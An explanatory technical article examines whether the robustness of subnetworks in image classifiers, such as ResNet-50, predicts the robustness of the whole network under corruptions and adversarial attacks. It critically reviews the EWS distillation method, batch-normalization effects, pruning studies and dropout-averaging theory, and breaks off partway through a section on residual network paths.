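# Whether the robustness of subnetworks predicts the robustness of the whole network, and distillation to strengthen weak subnetworks

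## Subnetworks, robustness and distillation explained

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of an image and outputs a probability for each class, such as "cat" or "truck". A classifier can be very accurate on ordinary photographs, yet its accuracy can fall sharply when they are noisy, blurred, or deliberately altered to cause an error. Robustness is the ability to stay accurate under such changes.

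Researchers usually measure the robustness of the whole network. But a trained network also contains an enormous number of smaller networks, which anyone can run by switching off some of its parts. In *Improving Corruption and Adversarial Robustness by Enhancing Weak Subnets*, Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2022) proposed that the worst of these smaller networks are linked to the fragility of the whole, and built a training method based on this, EWS ("enhancing weak subnets"). Whether they are right depends a good deal on what counts as a smaller network, which kind of robustness is measured, and what "linked to" means.

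### Networks inside a network

The full network is the trained classifier with nothing removed. Most of the classifiers discussed here are convolutional, which means each layer slides a set of small filters over its input. Each filter produces one channel, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each place. A residual network, or ResNet, groups its layers into blocks with two parallel paths. The residual path runs the block's input through a few layers, the skip connection passes the input unchanged, and the block adds the two results.

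For example, a block with these two paths might have a single layer of four channels on its residual path, with each channel reduced to one number for simplicity. If the input is (1, 0, 2, 1) and the layer turns it into (2, 1, 4, 3), the full block outputs their sum, (3, 1, 6, 4).

A subnetwork keeps only some of a network's parts, and its width, ρ, is the fraction it keeps. In the scheme of Guo and colleagues, this fraction applies separately to the paths of each block and to the channels of each layer. At a width of 0.5, the small block keeps one path of two and two channels of four. Suppose the draw selects the residual path and channels 1 and 3. The block then outputs (2, 0, 4, 0). Training has tuned the next block's weights to sums like (3, 1, 6, 4), so there is no particular reason to expect that block to work well with this input.

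This toy block has seven subnetworks of width 0.5. Six keep the residual path with a different pair of channels, and one keeps only the skip connection. Sixteen such blocks in a row allow 7¹⁶ combinations, about 33 trillion. Nobody can test them all, so any claim about the subnetworks of a real network is based on a sample or a search.

A mask is a list with a one for each part of the network that is kept and a zero for each part that is removed. The mask for the channels above is (1, 0, 1, 0). Masks can also apply to single weights instead of whole channels. The output of a network with weights θ on an image x is usually written f(x; θ), and the output of its subnetwork is f(x; m ⊙ θ), where m is the mask and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

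This literature discusses two kinds of subnetwork, weak and sparse. A weak subnetwork has particularly low accuracy for its width. It uses the full network's weights unchanged, and researchers find it by drawing masks at random or by searching for masks that give low accuracy. Researchers make a sparse subnetwork by pruning the weights or channels that seem to matter least, so that accuracy stays high, and they often train the remaining weights further.

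Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed the best-known idea about sparse subnetworks in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They hypothesised that a randomly initialised network contains a subnetwork that, when trained alone from its starting weights, can match the full network's test accuracy without needing more training steps. They looked for these "winning tickets" by training the full network, deleting its smallest weights and resetting the remaining weights to their starting values. The tickets they found had at most 10–20% of the original weights.

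A robust sparse subnetwork is thus evidence of what a small network can achieve after selection and retraining, but much weaker evidence of how the parts of the original network behave with their existing weights.

Dropout, an older technique, also trains subnetworks. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava, Krizhevsky and colleagues (2012) switched off each hidden unit with probability 0.5 each time a training example was presented, so that no unit could rely on particular others. Each training step therefore updates a randomly drawn subnetwork. A network with N such units has 2ᴺ possible subnetworks, all sharing weights, and *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) points out that any given one is trained rarely or never. At test time the full network runs, with its activations scaled down to compensate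 for the extra units. Dropout does not try to identify weak subnetworks, so it is the natural baseline for a method that does.

### Corrupted images

Corruption robustness is accuracy on images degraded by noise, blur, weather or compression. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard tests, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity to the validation photographs of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, making 75 versions of the set. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images in ten classes. Under the rules, researchers should not train on the test corruptions, because the tests are meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions it was not trained on.

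Results on CIFAR-10-C usually appear as plain error, the percentage of corrupted images that the network gets wrong. ImageNet-C has its own measure, the mean corruption error (mCE). Some corruptions are simply harder than others, and Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an early convolutional network from 2012. For a network f and a corruption c, with E standing for the error at severity s,

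$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

and the mCE is the average of this ratio over all 15 corruptions. Here is the sum for an invented network and only two corruptions:

| Corruption | Network's errors at severities 1 to 5 (%) | Total | AlexNet's total | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 300 | 400 | 75% |
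| Brightness | 20, 22, 25, 28, 35 | 130 | 260 | 50% |

The network's mCE is 62.5%, where lower is better, but its plain average error, the share of images it gets wrong, is 43%. A one-point drop in mCE is also not the same as a one-point drop in error. Some papers avoid this confusion by not dividing by AlexNet's error. *NoisyMix* (2022), for example, reports plain average accuracy over corruptions and severities, where higher is better.

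A network can improve its mCE by becoming more accurate on all images, including clean ones, while still losing as much accuracy to corruption as before. To separate the two effects, Hendrycks and Dietterich also compute a relative mCE, which subtracts the clean error from each term before dividing. If the invented network has a clean error of 20% and AlexNet one of 40%, the noise ratio becomes (300 − 100) / (400 − 200), or 100%. The network loses as much accuracy to noise as AlexNet does, although its ordinary corruption error of 75% looks like an improvement. A standard ResNet-50 shows the same pattern, with an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%, so it loses slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet does. Evaluating a method that lowers both clean and corrupted error therefore requires checking the robustness gap, which is the drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted images.

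A companion test, ImageNet-P, measures how stable a network's predictions are. It uses sequences of more than 30 frames in which a photograph changes slightly, for instance by tilting or getting brighter. The flip probability is the share of frames on which the network's top prediction differs from its prediction for the previous frame (or, in noise sequences, for the clean first frame). The mean flip rate (mFR) is this probability divided by AlexNet's and averaged over the ten types of change. A network that gave every frame the same wrong label would get a perfect score of zero, so the mFR is informative only alongside the network's accuracy.

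A large modern model's good score on ImageNet-C may only reflect exposure to similar corrupted pictures in training. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures are easy to find in the web-scale collections now used as training data, and that scores on ImageNet-C are levelling off. This is less of a concern for a ResNet trained only on clean ImageNet photographs, because the corruptions are still new to it.

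### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is computed to make a particular network misclassify it, whereas corruptions arise without regard to the network. Given an image x that the network classifies correctly and a bound ε on how far x may change, an adversarial example is any image within that bound that the network misclassifies. The usual bound for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so no colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by more than 8.

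The most common way of finding such images is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the true label y. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to increase the loss. The attack moves each value by a small amount α in that direction, and Π then moves any value outside the permitted range back to the edge of the range. For example, a value that starts at 100 and increases in steps of 3 goes to 103, then 106, and then stops at 108, the edge of the range.

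Adversarial training makes a network more robust by training it on attacked images. At every training step, an inner step searches for the permitted change to an image that raises the loss most, and an outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images. A subnetwork might therefore be less robust than its full network simply because it has less capacity.

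If PGD fails to find an adversarial image, there may be none, or PGD may have searched badly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some failures to a fixed step size and others to the loss. When a network puts almost all its probability on the correct class, the gradient can round to exactly zero, which gives PGD no direction to follow. Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines two improved versions of PGD with two attacks of other kinds, one of which uses no gradients. It needs no tuning by the user. They ran it on more than 50 published classifiers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in all but two cases, and for 13 models it fell by more than 10%. They propose AutoAttack as a minimum test, since a stronger attack could lower the figure further.

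Making a network adversarially robust also lowers its accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at the 8/255 bound classifies 93.6% of images correctly when they are clean and 75.28% under AutoAttack. The average model in that group is about 7.6 points less accurate on clean images than an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

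Corruption robustness measures average performance under changes chosen without regard to the network, such as blur, while adversarial robustness measures performance under the worst change within a bound. A finding about subnetworks and blur therefore needs a separate test before it can be extended to adversarial images. The result of that test also depends on which network's gradient the attacker used, because an image computed against the full network may not be the worst image for one of its subnetworks.

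### Distillation

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) argued that these probabilities carry more information than the label. For example, a picture of a BMW has a very small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a far larger one than of being mistaken for a carrot, and the label "BMW" doesn't include this information. In their experiment with handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's outputs. They first softened those outputs by dividing the scores used to compute them by a "temperature", which enlarges the small probabilities so that they have more influence on training.

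The student needs a measure of how far its probabilities are from the teacher's, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For teacher probabilities p and student probabilities q it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the teacher gives a picture of a cat 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for truck. Student A gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and student B gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Training on the label alone would penalise both equally, since both give cat 0.5. The KL divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.10 for A and about 0.24 for B, which gives truck a much higher probability than the teacher does. Swapping p and q gives a different number.

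Distillation also passes the teacher's mistakes to the student. If the teacher classifies a blurred cat as a truck, the student learns to do the same. In EWS, the teacher is the full network and the student is one of its weak subnetworks. They share weights, so a training step that changes the student usually changes the teacher too.

### Three meanings of "predicts"

Guo and colleagues write that weak subnetworks are correlated with the full network's lack of robustness, and elsewhere that they may "hamper" its performance. These are different claims, and the question of whether subnetwork robustness predicts full-network robustness has three possible readings.

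Within one network, the claim that the robustness of subnetworks predicts the robustness of the whole network means that the subnetworks and the full network lose accuracy on the same inputs. This is easy to check and would be surprising if false, because a badly blurred photograph holds less information and almost any classifier does worse on it.

Across networks, the claim means that among many trained networks, those with more robust subnetworks are themselves more robust. Using subnetworks as a diagnostic requires this to be true, and it does not follow from the within-network claim. For example, the subnetworks of two networks might all drop from 60% accuracy to 20% under noise, while one full network drops to 50% and the other to 30%. In each network, the subnetworks and the full network all lose accuracy, but the subnetworks' accuracy can't be used to predict which full network does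 better under noise. A correlation across networks could also have a common cause, such as size. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that going from DenseNet-121 to the larger DenseNet-161 cut the mCE from 73.4% to 66.4%, and extra size might well help the subnetworks and the full network separately.

The causal interpretation is that making subnetworks more robust makes the full network more robust. Only an intervention can test this, and the result is hard to interpret because the weights are shared, so training a subnetwork also changes the full network directly. If the full network improves, the reason may be that its weak subnetworks were strengthened, or that the extra training helped in the way dropout does, regardless of which subnetworks were trained. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to give randomly chosen subnetworks the same training as the weak ones and compare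 the results.

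## Measurements: sampled subnetworks beside the whole network

The idea that weak subnetworks are linked to a network's fragility came from one experiment. Guo and colleagues drew 1,000 random subnetworks of width 0.7 from a ResNet-50 trained normally on ImageNet. They tested these subnetworks, with no further training, alongside the full network on clean photographs, noisy ones from ImageNet-C and adversarial images made with PGD.

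More than half of the subnetworks classified fewer than 20% of clean photographs correctly, while the full network classified 76.1% correctly. Noise cut the full network's accuracy to 29.3% and the attack cut it to 3.9%, and the subnetworks got worse as well. Guo and colleagues describe the correlation between weak subnetworks and poor robustness as strong but give no coefficient.

This comparison has two published versions. The first plots confidence, the average probability that a subnetwork gives to the correct class, and more than half of the subnetworks scored below 0.3 on clean images. But subnetworks with the same confidence can have very different accuracies. A subnetwork with a confidence of 0.3 could give the correct class a probability of 1 on 30% of the images and 0 on the rest, for an accuracy of 30%. It could also give the correct class 0.3 on every image, spread the remaining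 0.7 evenly over the other 999 classes, and get every image right. The revised version plots accuracy instead, and it compares four training methods, while the first compared only ordinary training and EWS.

### Three kinds of image and four ways of training

Comparing accuracy on clean, noisy and adversarial images in one network tests only the within-network claim that the subnetworks and the full network lose accuracy on the same kinds of images. Almost any two classifiers would do so. A more informative test would check whether the subnetworks' mistakes match the full network's more closely than an unrelated network's mistakes do, given similar accuracy. That requires comparing results on individual images, because two classifiers can both score 30% on a set while getting different images right.

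It is also unclear whether the subnetworks are less robust than the full network or only less accurate. The full network loses 46.8 points of accuracy to noise. A subnetwork with 20% clean accuracy can lose at most 20 points, so it will always look more robust by the robustness gap. The share of clean accuracy kept under noise can give the opposite result. The full network keeps 39%, whereas a subnetwork that fell from 20% to 5% would keep only 25%.

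The results on adversarial images are weaker evidence than they seem. If the attack followed the full network's gradients, the subnetworks saw images designed to fool a different but closely related network, and their low accuracy means that the attack transfers. If the attack computed new images for each subnetwork, low accuracy is expected, because this ResNet-50 had no adversarial training. In either case, the full network's accuracy is only 3.9%, which leaves very little room to see whether any subnetwork's accuracy tracks it.

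The comparison of training methods bears on the across-network claim that networks with more robust subnetworks are themselves more robust, but four methods are very few data points for testing it. Even if subnetwork accuracy and full-network accuracy were unrelated, they would rank the four methods in the same order one time in 24.

Including EWS in such a comparison is also a problem because EWS trains subnetworks directly. Their robustness should therefore improve whether or not it is related to the full network's robustness. If the full network improves too, the training method may have caused both improvements separately.

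A width of 0.7 also removes about half the weights in a convolution between two layers, because each layer keeps 70% of its channels and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A residual block has two paths, and 0.7 of two is 1.4, which has to be rounded to one or two. If it is rounded to one, each of the 16 blocks in a ResNet-50 loses either its skip connection or its whole residual path, and poor accuracy on clean images would be expected. If it is rounded to two, the subnetwork loses only channels.

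### Batch normalization

Some of the subnetworks' weakness could come from a bookkeeping mismatch that has little to do with what their weights have learned. A ResNet uses batch normalization, a step that rescales each channel so that its values have a steady average and spread. For a value x in a given channel, the step computes

$$\hat{x} = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

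Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the channel's values, γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learns, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch of images. At test time, the network uses running averages stored during training. Typically, each training step keeps 90% of the old average and adds 10% of the new batch's value.

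The stored μ and σ² describe the full network. Each value in a channel is a weighted sum over the previous layer's channels, so removing some of those channels changes the sum's mean and variance but not the stored values.

For example, if ten incoming channels each independently contribute an amount with mean 1 and variance 1, the stored mean and variance of their sum are both 10. After normalization (with γ = 1 and β = 0), the channel averages 0 and about half of its values are positive. If only seven of the incoming channels are kept, the sum has mean 7 and variance 7, but the network still subtracts 10 and divides by √10, so the channel averages about −0.95. A ResNet usually sets negative values to zero at this point. If the values follow a bell curve, only about 13% of them are still positive. The next layer therefore receives much weaker input than it should, and adds its own mismatch.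 In a real network the shift differs in size and direction between channels, but it can build up in the same way over 50 layers.

Research on slimmable networks, which run at several widths so that one model can serve both fast and slow phones, suggests how much damage this can do. In *Slimmable Neural Networks*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) first trained a shared network at several widths with a single set of stored statistics. Training went smoothly because it uses each batch's own mean and variance. At test time the network scored about 0.1% on ImageNet, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes.

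They then gave each width its own batch normalization and kept all the other weights shared. A ResNet-50 had an error of 24.0% at full width, 25.1% at width 0.75 and 27.9% at width 0.5, about the same as networks trained separately at those widths. Separate batch normalization, which accounts for only 0.2% of a ResNet-50's parameters, was therefore enough to raise accuracy from the level of guessing to nearly full accuracy.

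These results don't show how much of the subnetworks' weakness in the experiment by Guo and colleagues comes from the stored statistics. Yu and colleagues trained their networks to work at each width, while an ordinary ResNet-50 is not trained with channels missing. Slimmable networks also keep the same channels every time they run at a given width, and they keep all their paths. Even with correct statistics, a random subnetwork of an ordinary ResNet-50 would probably score well below 75% accuracy. But wrong statistics alone can reduce a working network to chance accuracy, so a subnetwork that scores below 20% may be much more accurate with correct statistics.

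The remedy takes little compute. Yu and Huang (2019), in *Universally Slimmable Networks and Improved Training Techniques*, fix the weights after training, run some training images through each subnetwork and record the new means and variances. They found that about 1,000 randomly chosen images were enough for accurate estimates. *ParaDiS* (2021), a later method for slimmable networks, uses the same calibration step. Testing 1,000 subnetworks on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images takes 50 million runs, and recalibrating them first with 1,000 images each would add only one million, or 2%.

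Guo and colleagues do not mention recalibration when they describe how they draw and score subnetworks. They mention it only as a method other researchers have used to make whole networks more robust to corrupted images. It is therefore unclear how much weaker their weak subnetworks are than the full network once both have suitable statistics.

That other use of recalibration suggests a possible common cause. Noise and blur also shift the means and variances inside a network, which is why updating the statistics on corrupted images can help. A network that tolerates such shifts might do well on noisy images and also have strong subnetworks, without either causing the other. Checking this would require recalibrating the subnetworks on clean images only, because recalibrating them on noisy images would repair the damage from both the noise and the missing channels, and the two effects could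 not be separated.

### Removing parts of one block

Guo and colleagues also tested where in the network removing parts does the most harm. For each block in turn, they kept a random half of its paths and channels, left every other block whole, and averaged the ImageNet error over 100 such subnetworks. The error was highest for the blocks just after a downsampling step, which reduces the resolution of the network's grids, and lowest for the last two blocks. Training with EWS lowered the error for every block.

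This changes the network less than cutting all of it to 70%, and it limits the batch normalization problem to the altered block and the layers after it. The last two blocks have few layers after them where a mismatch could grow. That may partly explain why they tolerate removal so well, but it wouldn't explain the peaks after downsampling.

The averages also combine two very different kinds of damage, because each draw removes either the skip connection or the residual path. Every draw that removes the residual path gives the same subnetwork. If both paths are equally likely to be removed, about 50 of the 100 draws for a block give that subnetwork.

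Guo and colleagues ran this test on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the results indicate which blocks are most damaging to lose on clean images. They give no direct evidence about which blocks make the network fragile under noise or blur.

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that tolerance of removal and tolerance of corruption are different things. The study measured how much corruption changes the output of individual channels at different depths of a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. The share of stable channels fell steadily from the first layers to the last, for noise, fog and other corruptions. So the deepest layers were the most sensitive to corruption, although in the tests by Guo and colleagues the deepest blocks best tolerated losing parts. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different networks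 and a channel's score partly reflects what earlier layers pass on to it. Still, it would be risky to use tolerance of removal as a stand-in for tolerance of corruption.

### Keeping the stable half of the first layer

Yang and colleagues went on to test whether the stable channels matter for the network's robustness. They worked with the stem of a trained ResNet-18, its first stage, and gave each channel P a sensitivity score for each corruption h:

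$$\bar{D}(P,h)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lVert P(x_i)-P(h(x_i))\rVert}{\lVert x_i-h(x_i)\rVert}$$

The numerator is how much corrupting image x_i changes the channel's output, and the denominator is how much it changes the image. If noise changes an image by 2 units and a channel's output by 1, the ratio for that image is 0.5. The score is the average ratio over N images, and a low score means a stable channel.

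They then split the stem's channels into a stable half and a sensitive half, and set one half to zero. They fitted a new linear classifier on top of the network, using only clean images, because the later layers had adapted to the complete stem. They did the same for shortened versions of the network that stop after an early, middle or late stage. Finally, they measured the robustness gap.

Keeping the stable half gave a smaller gap than keeping the sensitive half, both with all the layers and in all three shortened versions. The advantage was consistent across 15 types of corruption.

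The design has an advantage over random sampling of subnetworks because both halves contain the same number of channels, so any difference between them isn't simply the effect of having fewer. Refitting the classifier also repairs some of the mismatch that removing channels causes, at least at the last layer. But Yang and colleagues selected channels that were stable under a corruption and then tested the network on that same corruption, which made a smaller gap fairly likely from the start. Their "full model" in this test is also missing half its stem, so it is a subnetwork in the terms used here. The experiment shows that subnetworks of one network differ in their robustness gap depending on which early channels they keep, but it does not compare full networks with each other.

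They report only the gap for this experiment, not the accuracy on corrupted images, and a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy. A channel that gave the same output for every image would have a perfect sensitivity score of zero but be useless for classification. For example, if a network with the stable half scored 60% on clean images and 35% on corrupted ones, and with the sensitive half scored 66% and 38%, the stable half would have the smaller gap but also the lower accuracy on corrupted images.

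This happened in another of their experiments. While developing a training method, they kept only a certain share of the most stable stem channels, filled the remaining places with altered copies of those channels, and trained the network. The table gives their accuracy figures and the gap calculated from them.

| Stable channels kept | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
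|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.2 | 32.9 | 36.3 |
| 50% | 69.1 | 34.3 | 34.8 |
| 40% | 68.6 | 35.4 | 33.2 |
| 30% | 68.4 | 35.3 | 33.1 |
| 15% | 66.0 | 34.6 | 31.4 |
| 10% | 62.4 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| 5% | 59.0 | 28.2 | 30.8 |

The gap shrinks all the way down the table and is smallest when 5% of the channels are kept. That network also has the lowest accuracy on corrupted images, 4.7 points below ordinary training, so the gap alone doesn't show which network is best. Eight runs of the default method with different random seeds ranged from 34.2% to 37.6% on corrupted images, so the small differences between keeping 30%, 40% and 50% probably mean little, but the drop at 5% is larger than that whole range.

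So the isolation experiment supports only the limited claim that networks built on stable early channels lose fewer accuracy points to corruption. It does not settle whether they also classify more corrupted images correctly.

### Comparing many networks

None of these experiments tests the across-network claim properly, because none compares many separately trained networks. Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021) made such a comparison in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, but they studied generalization rather than robustness. They trained 324 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with various widths, depths and training settings. They then measured each network's "prunability", the smallest fraction of its weights that it can keep before its loss on the training images rises by more than 10%. They pruned each network once without retraining, so the remaining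 weights were those of the full network.

They wanted to know whether prunability predicts the generalization gap, the difference between a network's errors on test and training images. Both sets of images are clean, so this is not the robustness gap.

The main measure was Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings of the same items. It is the number of pairs of networks that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

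Removing the smallest weights first gave a τ of 0.65, so the network that could tolerate more pruning also had the smaller generalization gap in about 82% of pairs. Removing weights at random, which is closer to drawing random subnetworks, gave a τ of 0.58. With 324 networks, the standard error of τ is only 0.037, so chance is not a plausible explanation. For four networks, the textbook formula gives 0.49, so a comparison of four training methods can establish little.

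Prunability was a good predictor but not the best. A measure based on how far training images lie from the boundaries between classes reached 0.81, and the sum of the losses during training reached 0.71.

The picture changes when only one setting varies at a time:

| Setting that varies | τ, smallest weights removed first | τ, random weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| All settings | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Dropout rate | 0.70 | 0.63 |
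| Depth | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Width | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Data augmentation | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Prunability strongly predicts generalization only when the dropout rate varies. A network trained with more dropout should cope better with missing parts, and dropout is also a standard way to narrow the generalization gap. Much of the overall correlation could therefore come from dropout improving both prunability and generalization. Kuhn and colleagues also ran a statistical test meant to detect direct causal links, and prunability scored 0.03, compared with 0.18 for the measure based on class boundaries. They concluded that it seems somewhat less likely that prunability directly causes generalization.

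A further experiment varied only the width of networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of images with 100 classes. τ was 0.36 for the loss on test images but only 0.13 for the share of those images that the networks misclassified. So even on clean images, a network's tolerance for losing weights can be a weak guide to how many mistakes it makes.

EWS may distort the comparison of training methods by Guo and colleagues in the same way that dropout may distort this one.

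Kuhn and colleagues' design could easily be adapted to robustness. Researchers would train a few hundred networks with the same architecture, varying settings such as the random seed, data augmentation and dropout rate. Because the architecture is shared, they could apply the same random masks to every network. After recalibrating batch normalization on clean images, they would measure the average accuracy of each network's subnetworks on corrupted images and compute τ between that average and the full network's accuracy. They would then repeat the calculation with one setting varying at a time, and again among networks with similar clean accuracy, because more accurate networks tend to do better on corrupted images. A τ that stayed high throughout would be good evidence for the across-network claim. If τ were high only when the dropout rate varied, subnetwork accuracy would be evidence of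 little beyond how the network was trained.

Even a high τ would have limited practical value if both measurements used the same corruptions. Anyone with noisy test images can run the full network on them once, which takes far less compute than running 1,000 subnetworks. Subnetworks would be more useful as a diagnostic if their accuracy on clean images, or on one kind of noise, predicted how the full network handles untested corruptions. Prunability has this advantage as a predictor of generalization, because it can be computed from the training images alone.

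## Theory: when a subnetwork's errors carry over to the whole network

If a full network's output were exactly an average of its subnetworks' outputs, their errors would set an upper bound on its error. The full network would then have low error whenever its subnetworks did, but it could also have low error when they didn't. Real networks only approximate such an average.

### The full network as an average

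The clearest version of this idea comes from research on dropout. In *Understanding Dropout*, Baldi and Sadowski start with a single unit that computes a weighted sum S of its inputs and turns it into a probability with the logistic function, σ(S) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Each way of removing inputs gives a subnetwork with its own sum and probability. They combine these probabilities with the normalized geometric mean. For two subnetworks, this means multiplying their probabilities for each class, taking the square root, and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

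Suppose one subnetwork gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the other gives it 0.2, and both give the rest to the same wrong class. The geometric means are √(0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.424 for the correct class and √(0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.283 for the wrong one. Dividing each by their sum, 0.707, gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

For a single logistic unit, Baldi and Sadowski proved that this mean equals σ of the average sum. If the unit keeps each input with probability p, multiplying every weight by p produces that average sum, so one run with the scaled weights gives the exact mean over all the subnetworks. Hinton and colleagues had reported the same result for networks with one hidden layer.

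In deeper networks the result is only approximate, because it relies on each hidden unit's normalized geometric mean being close to its ordinary average. Baldi and Sadowski estimate the difference as

$$E - \mathrm{NWGM} \approx \frac{V(1-2E)}{1-2V}$$

where E is the unit's average output over the subnetworks, V is the variance of that output, and NWGM is the normalized (weighted) geometric mean. For a unit with an average output of 0.2, the difference is about 0.006 if the variance is 0.01, but about 0.13 if the variance is 0.15. So the approximation gets worse as the subnetworks disagree more.

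Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013), in *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, tested the approximation on networks small enough to evaluate every subnetwork. Each network had 20 hidden units and so 2²⁰ subnetworks, about a million. They trained 50 networks on each of seven two-class tasks and found no significant difference in test error between the scaled network and the true geometric mean.

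But these networks were trained with dropout, which trains subnetworks to work on their own. An ordinary ResNet-50 is not trained this way, and its subnetworks often disagree strongly with the full network. The averaging picture is therefore least reliable for the networks whose subnetworks are weakest.

### A ceiling on the loss

Where the averaging picture does hold, it limits the log loss, which is −ln of the probability given to the correct class. Both Hinton and colleagues and Baldi and Sadowski state versions of this result without a proof, but the derivation is short. Let subnetwork i give class c the probability pᵢ(c), and let it have weight πᵢ in the average, with the weights adding up to 1. The normalized geometric mean is

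$$\bar p(c)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_i p_i(c)^{\pi_i}, \qquad Z=\sum_c\prod_i p_i(c)^{\pi_i}$$

Taking −ln for the correct class y gives

$$-\ln \bar p(y)=\sum_i \pi_i\left(-\ln p_i(y)\right)+\ln Z$$

The first term on the right is the subnetworks' average loss. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary mean of the same numbers, and the ordinary means for all the classes add up to 1. So Z is at most 1, ln Z is at most 0, and the loss of the mean is at most the subnetworks' average loss. In the example above, the average loss is 0.86 and the loss of the mean is 0.51.

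This bound holds for every image, including noisy and adversarial ones, so lowering the subnetworks' average loss on noisy images lowers the upper bound on the loss of their mean.

The mean of weak subnetworks isn't necessarily weak. Suppose that, for a picture of a cat, two subnetworks both assign a probability of 0.4 to cat. The first assigns 0.59 to dog and 0.01 to truck, and the second assigns 0.01 to dog and 0.59 to truck. Both are wrong, but their normalized geometric mean assigns 0.72 to cat, because each subnetwork assigns only 0.01 to the other's wrong answer.

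The ceiling is even less useful for error rates. A classifier that gets an image wrong gives the correct class a probability of at most 1/2, so its loss on that image is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The mean's error rate is therefore at most the subnetworks' average loss divided by ln 2. But the same minimum loss applies to each subnetwork's errors, so this ceiling is never lower than the subnetworks' average error rate. The random subnetworks that Guo and colleagues drew from a ResNet-50 averaged about 20% accuracy on clean photographs, which puts the ceiling at about 80% or higher, while the full network's actual error was 23.9%.

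The term ln Z measures how much the subnetworks disagree, so training could lower their average loss just by making them agree more, without changing their mean prediction. Baldi and Sadowski found the same split for a single linear unit with squared error. On average, dropout training minimises the error of the averaged unit plus a penalty on large weights, and this penalty is the spread of the subnetworks' outputs around their average.

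For example, suppose a unit has two inputs of 1, each kept with probability 0.5. Weights of 1 and 1 give subnetwork outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 2, while weights of 3 and −1 give 0, 3, −1 and 2. The average is 1 in both cases. If the target is also 1, the average has no error with either pair of weights, but the mean squared error of the subnetworks is five times as large with the second pair.

Training subnetworks may still help in ways that averaging does not explain. Warde-Farley and colleagues trained 360 separate networks on handwritten digits, each with its own fixed dropout mask, and averaged their predictions. The error was 1.66%, compared with 1.06% for a single network trained with dropout. They had tuned the settings for dropout, which favoured the single network, but the result suggests that sharing weights among subnetworks helps. They also tried updating each randomly drawn subnetwork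 to improve the average prediction of all the subnetworks, rather than its own prediction. This gave no discernible gain over ordinary training. Both results concern clean digits, so they are only indirect evidence about corrupted or adversarial images.

### Paths through a residual network

Residual networks have another structure that resembles an average. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, expand the sums that the blocks compute. With input y₀ and two blocks f₁ and f₂, the output is

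$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\left(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\right)$$

At each block, information can pass through the residual layers or skip them, so two blocks give four paths and n blocks give 2ⁿ.

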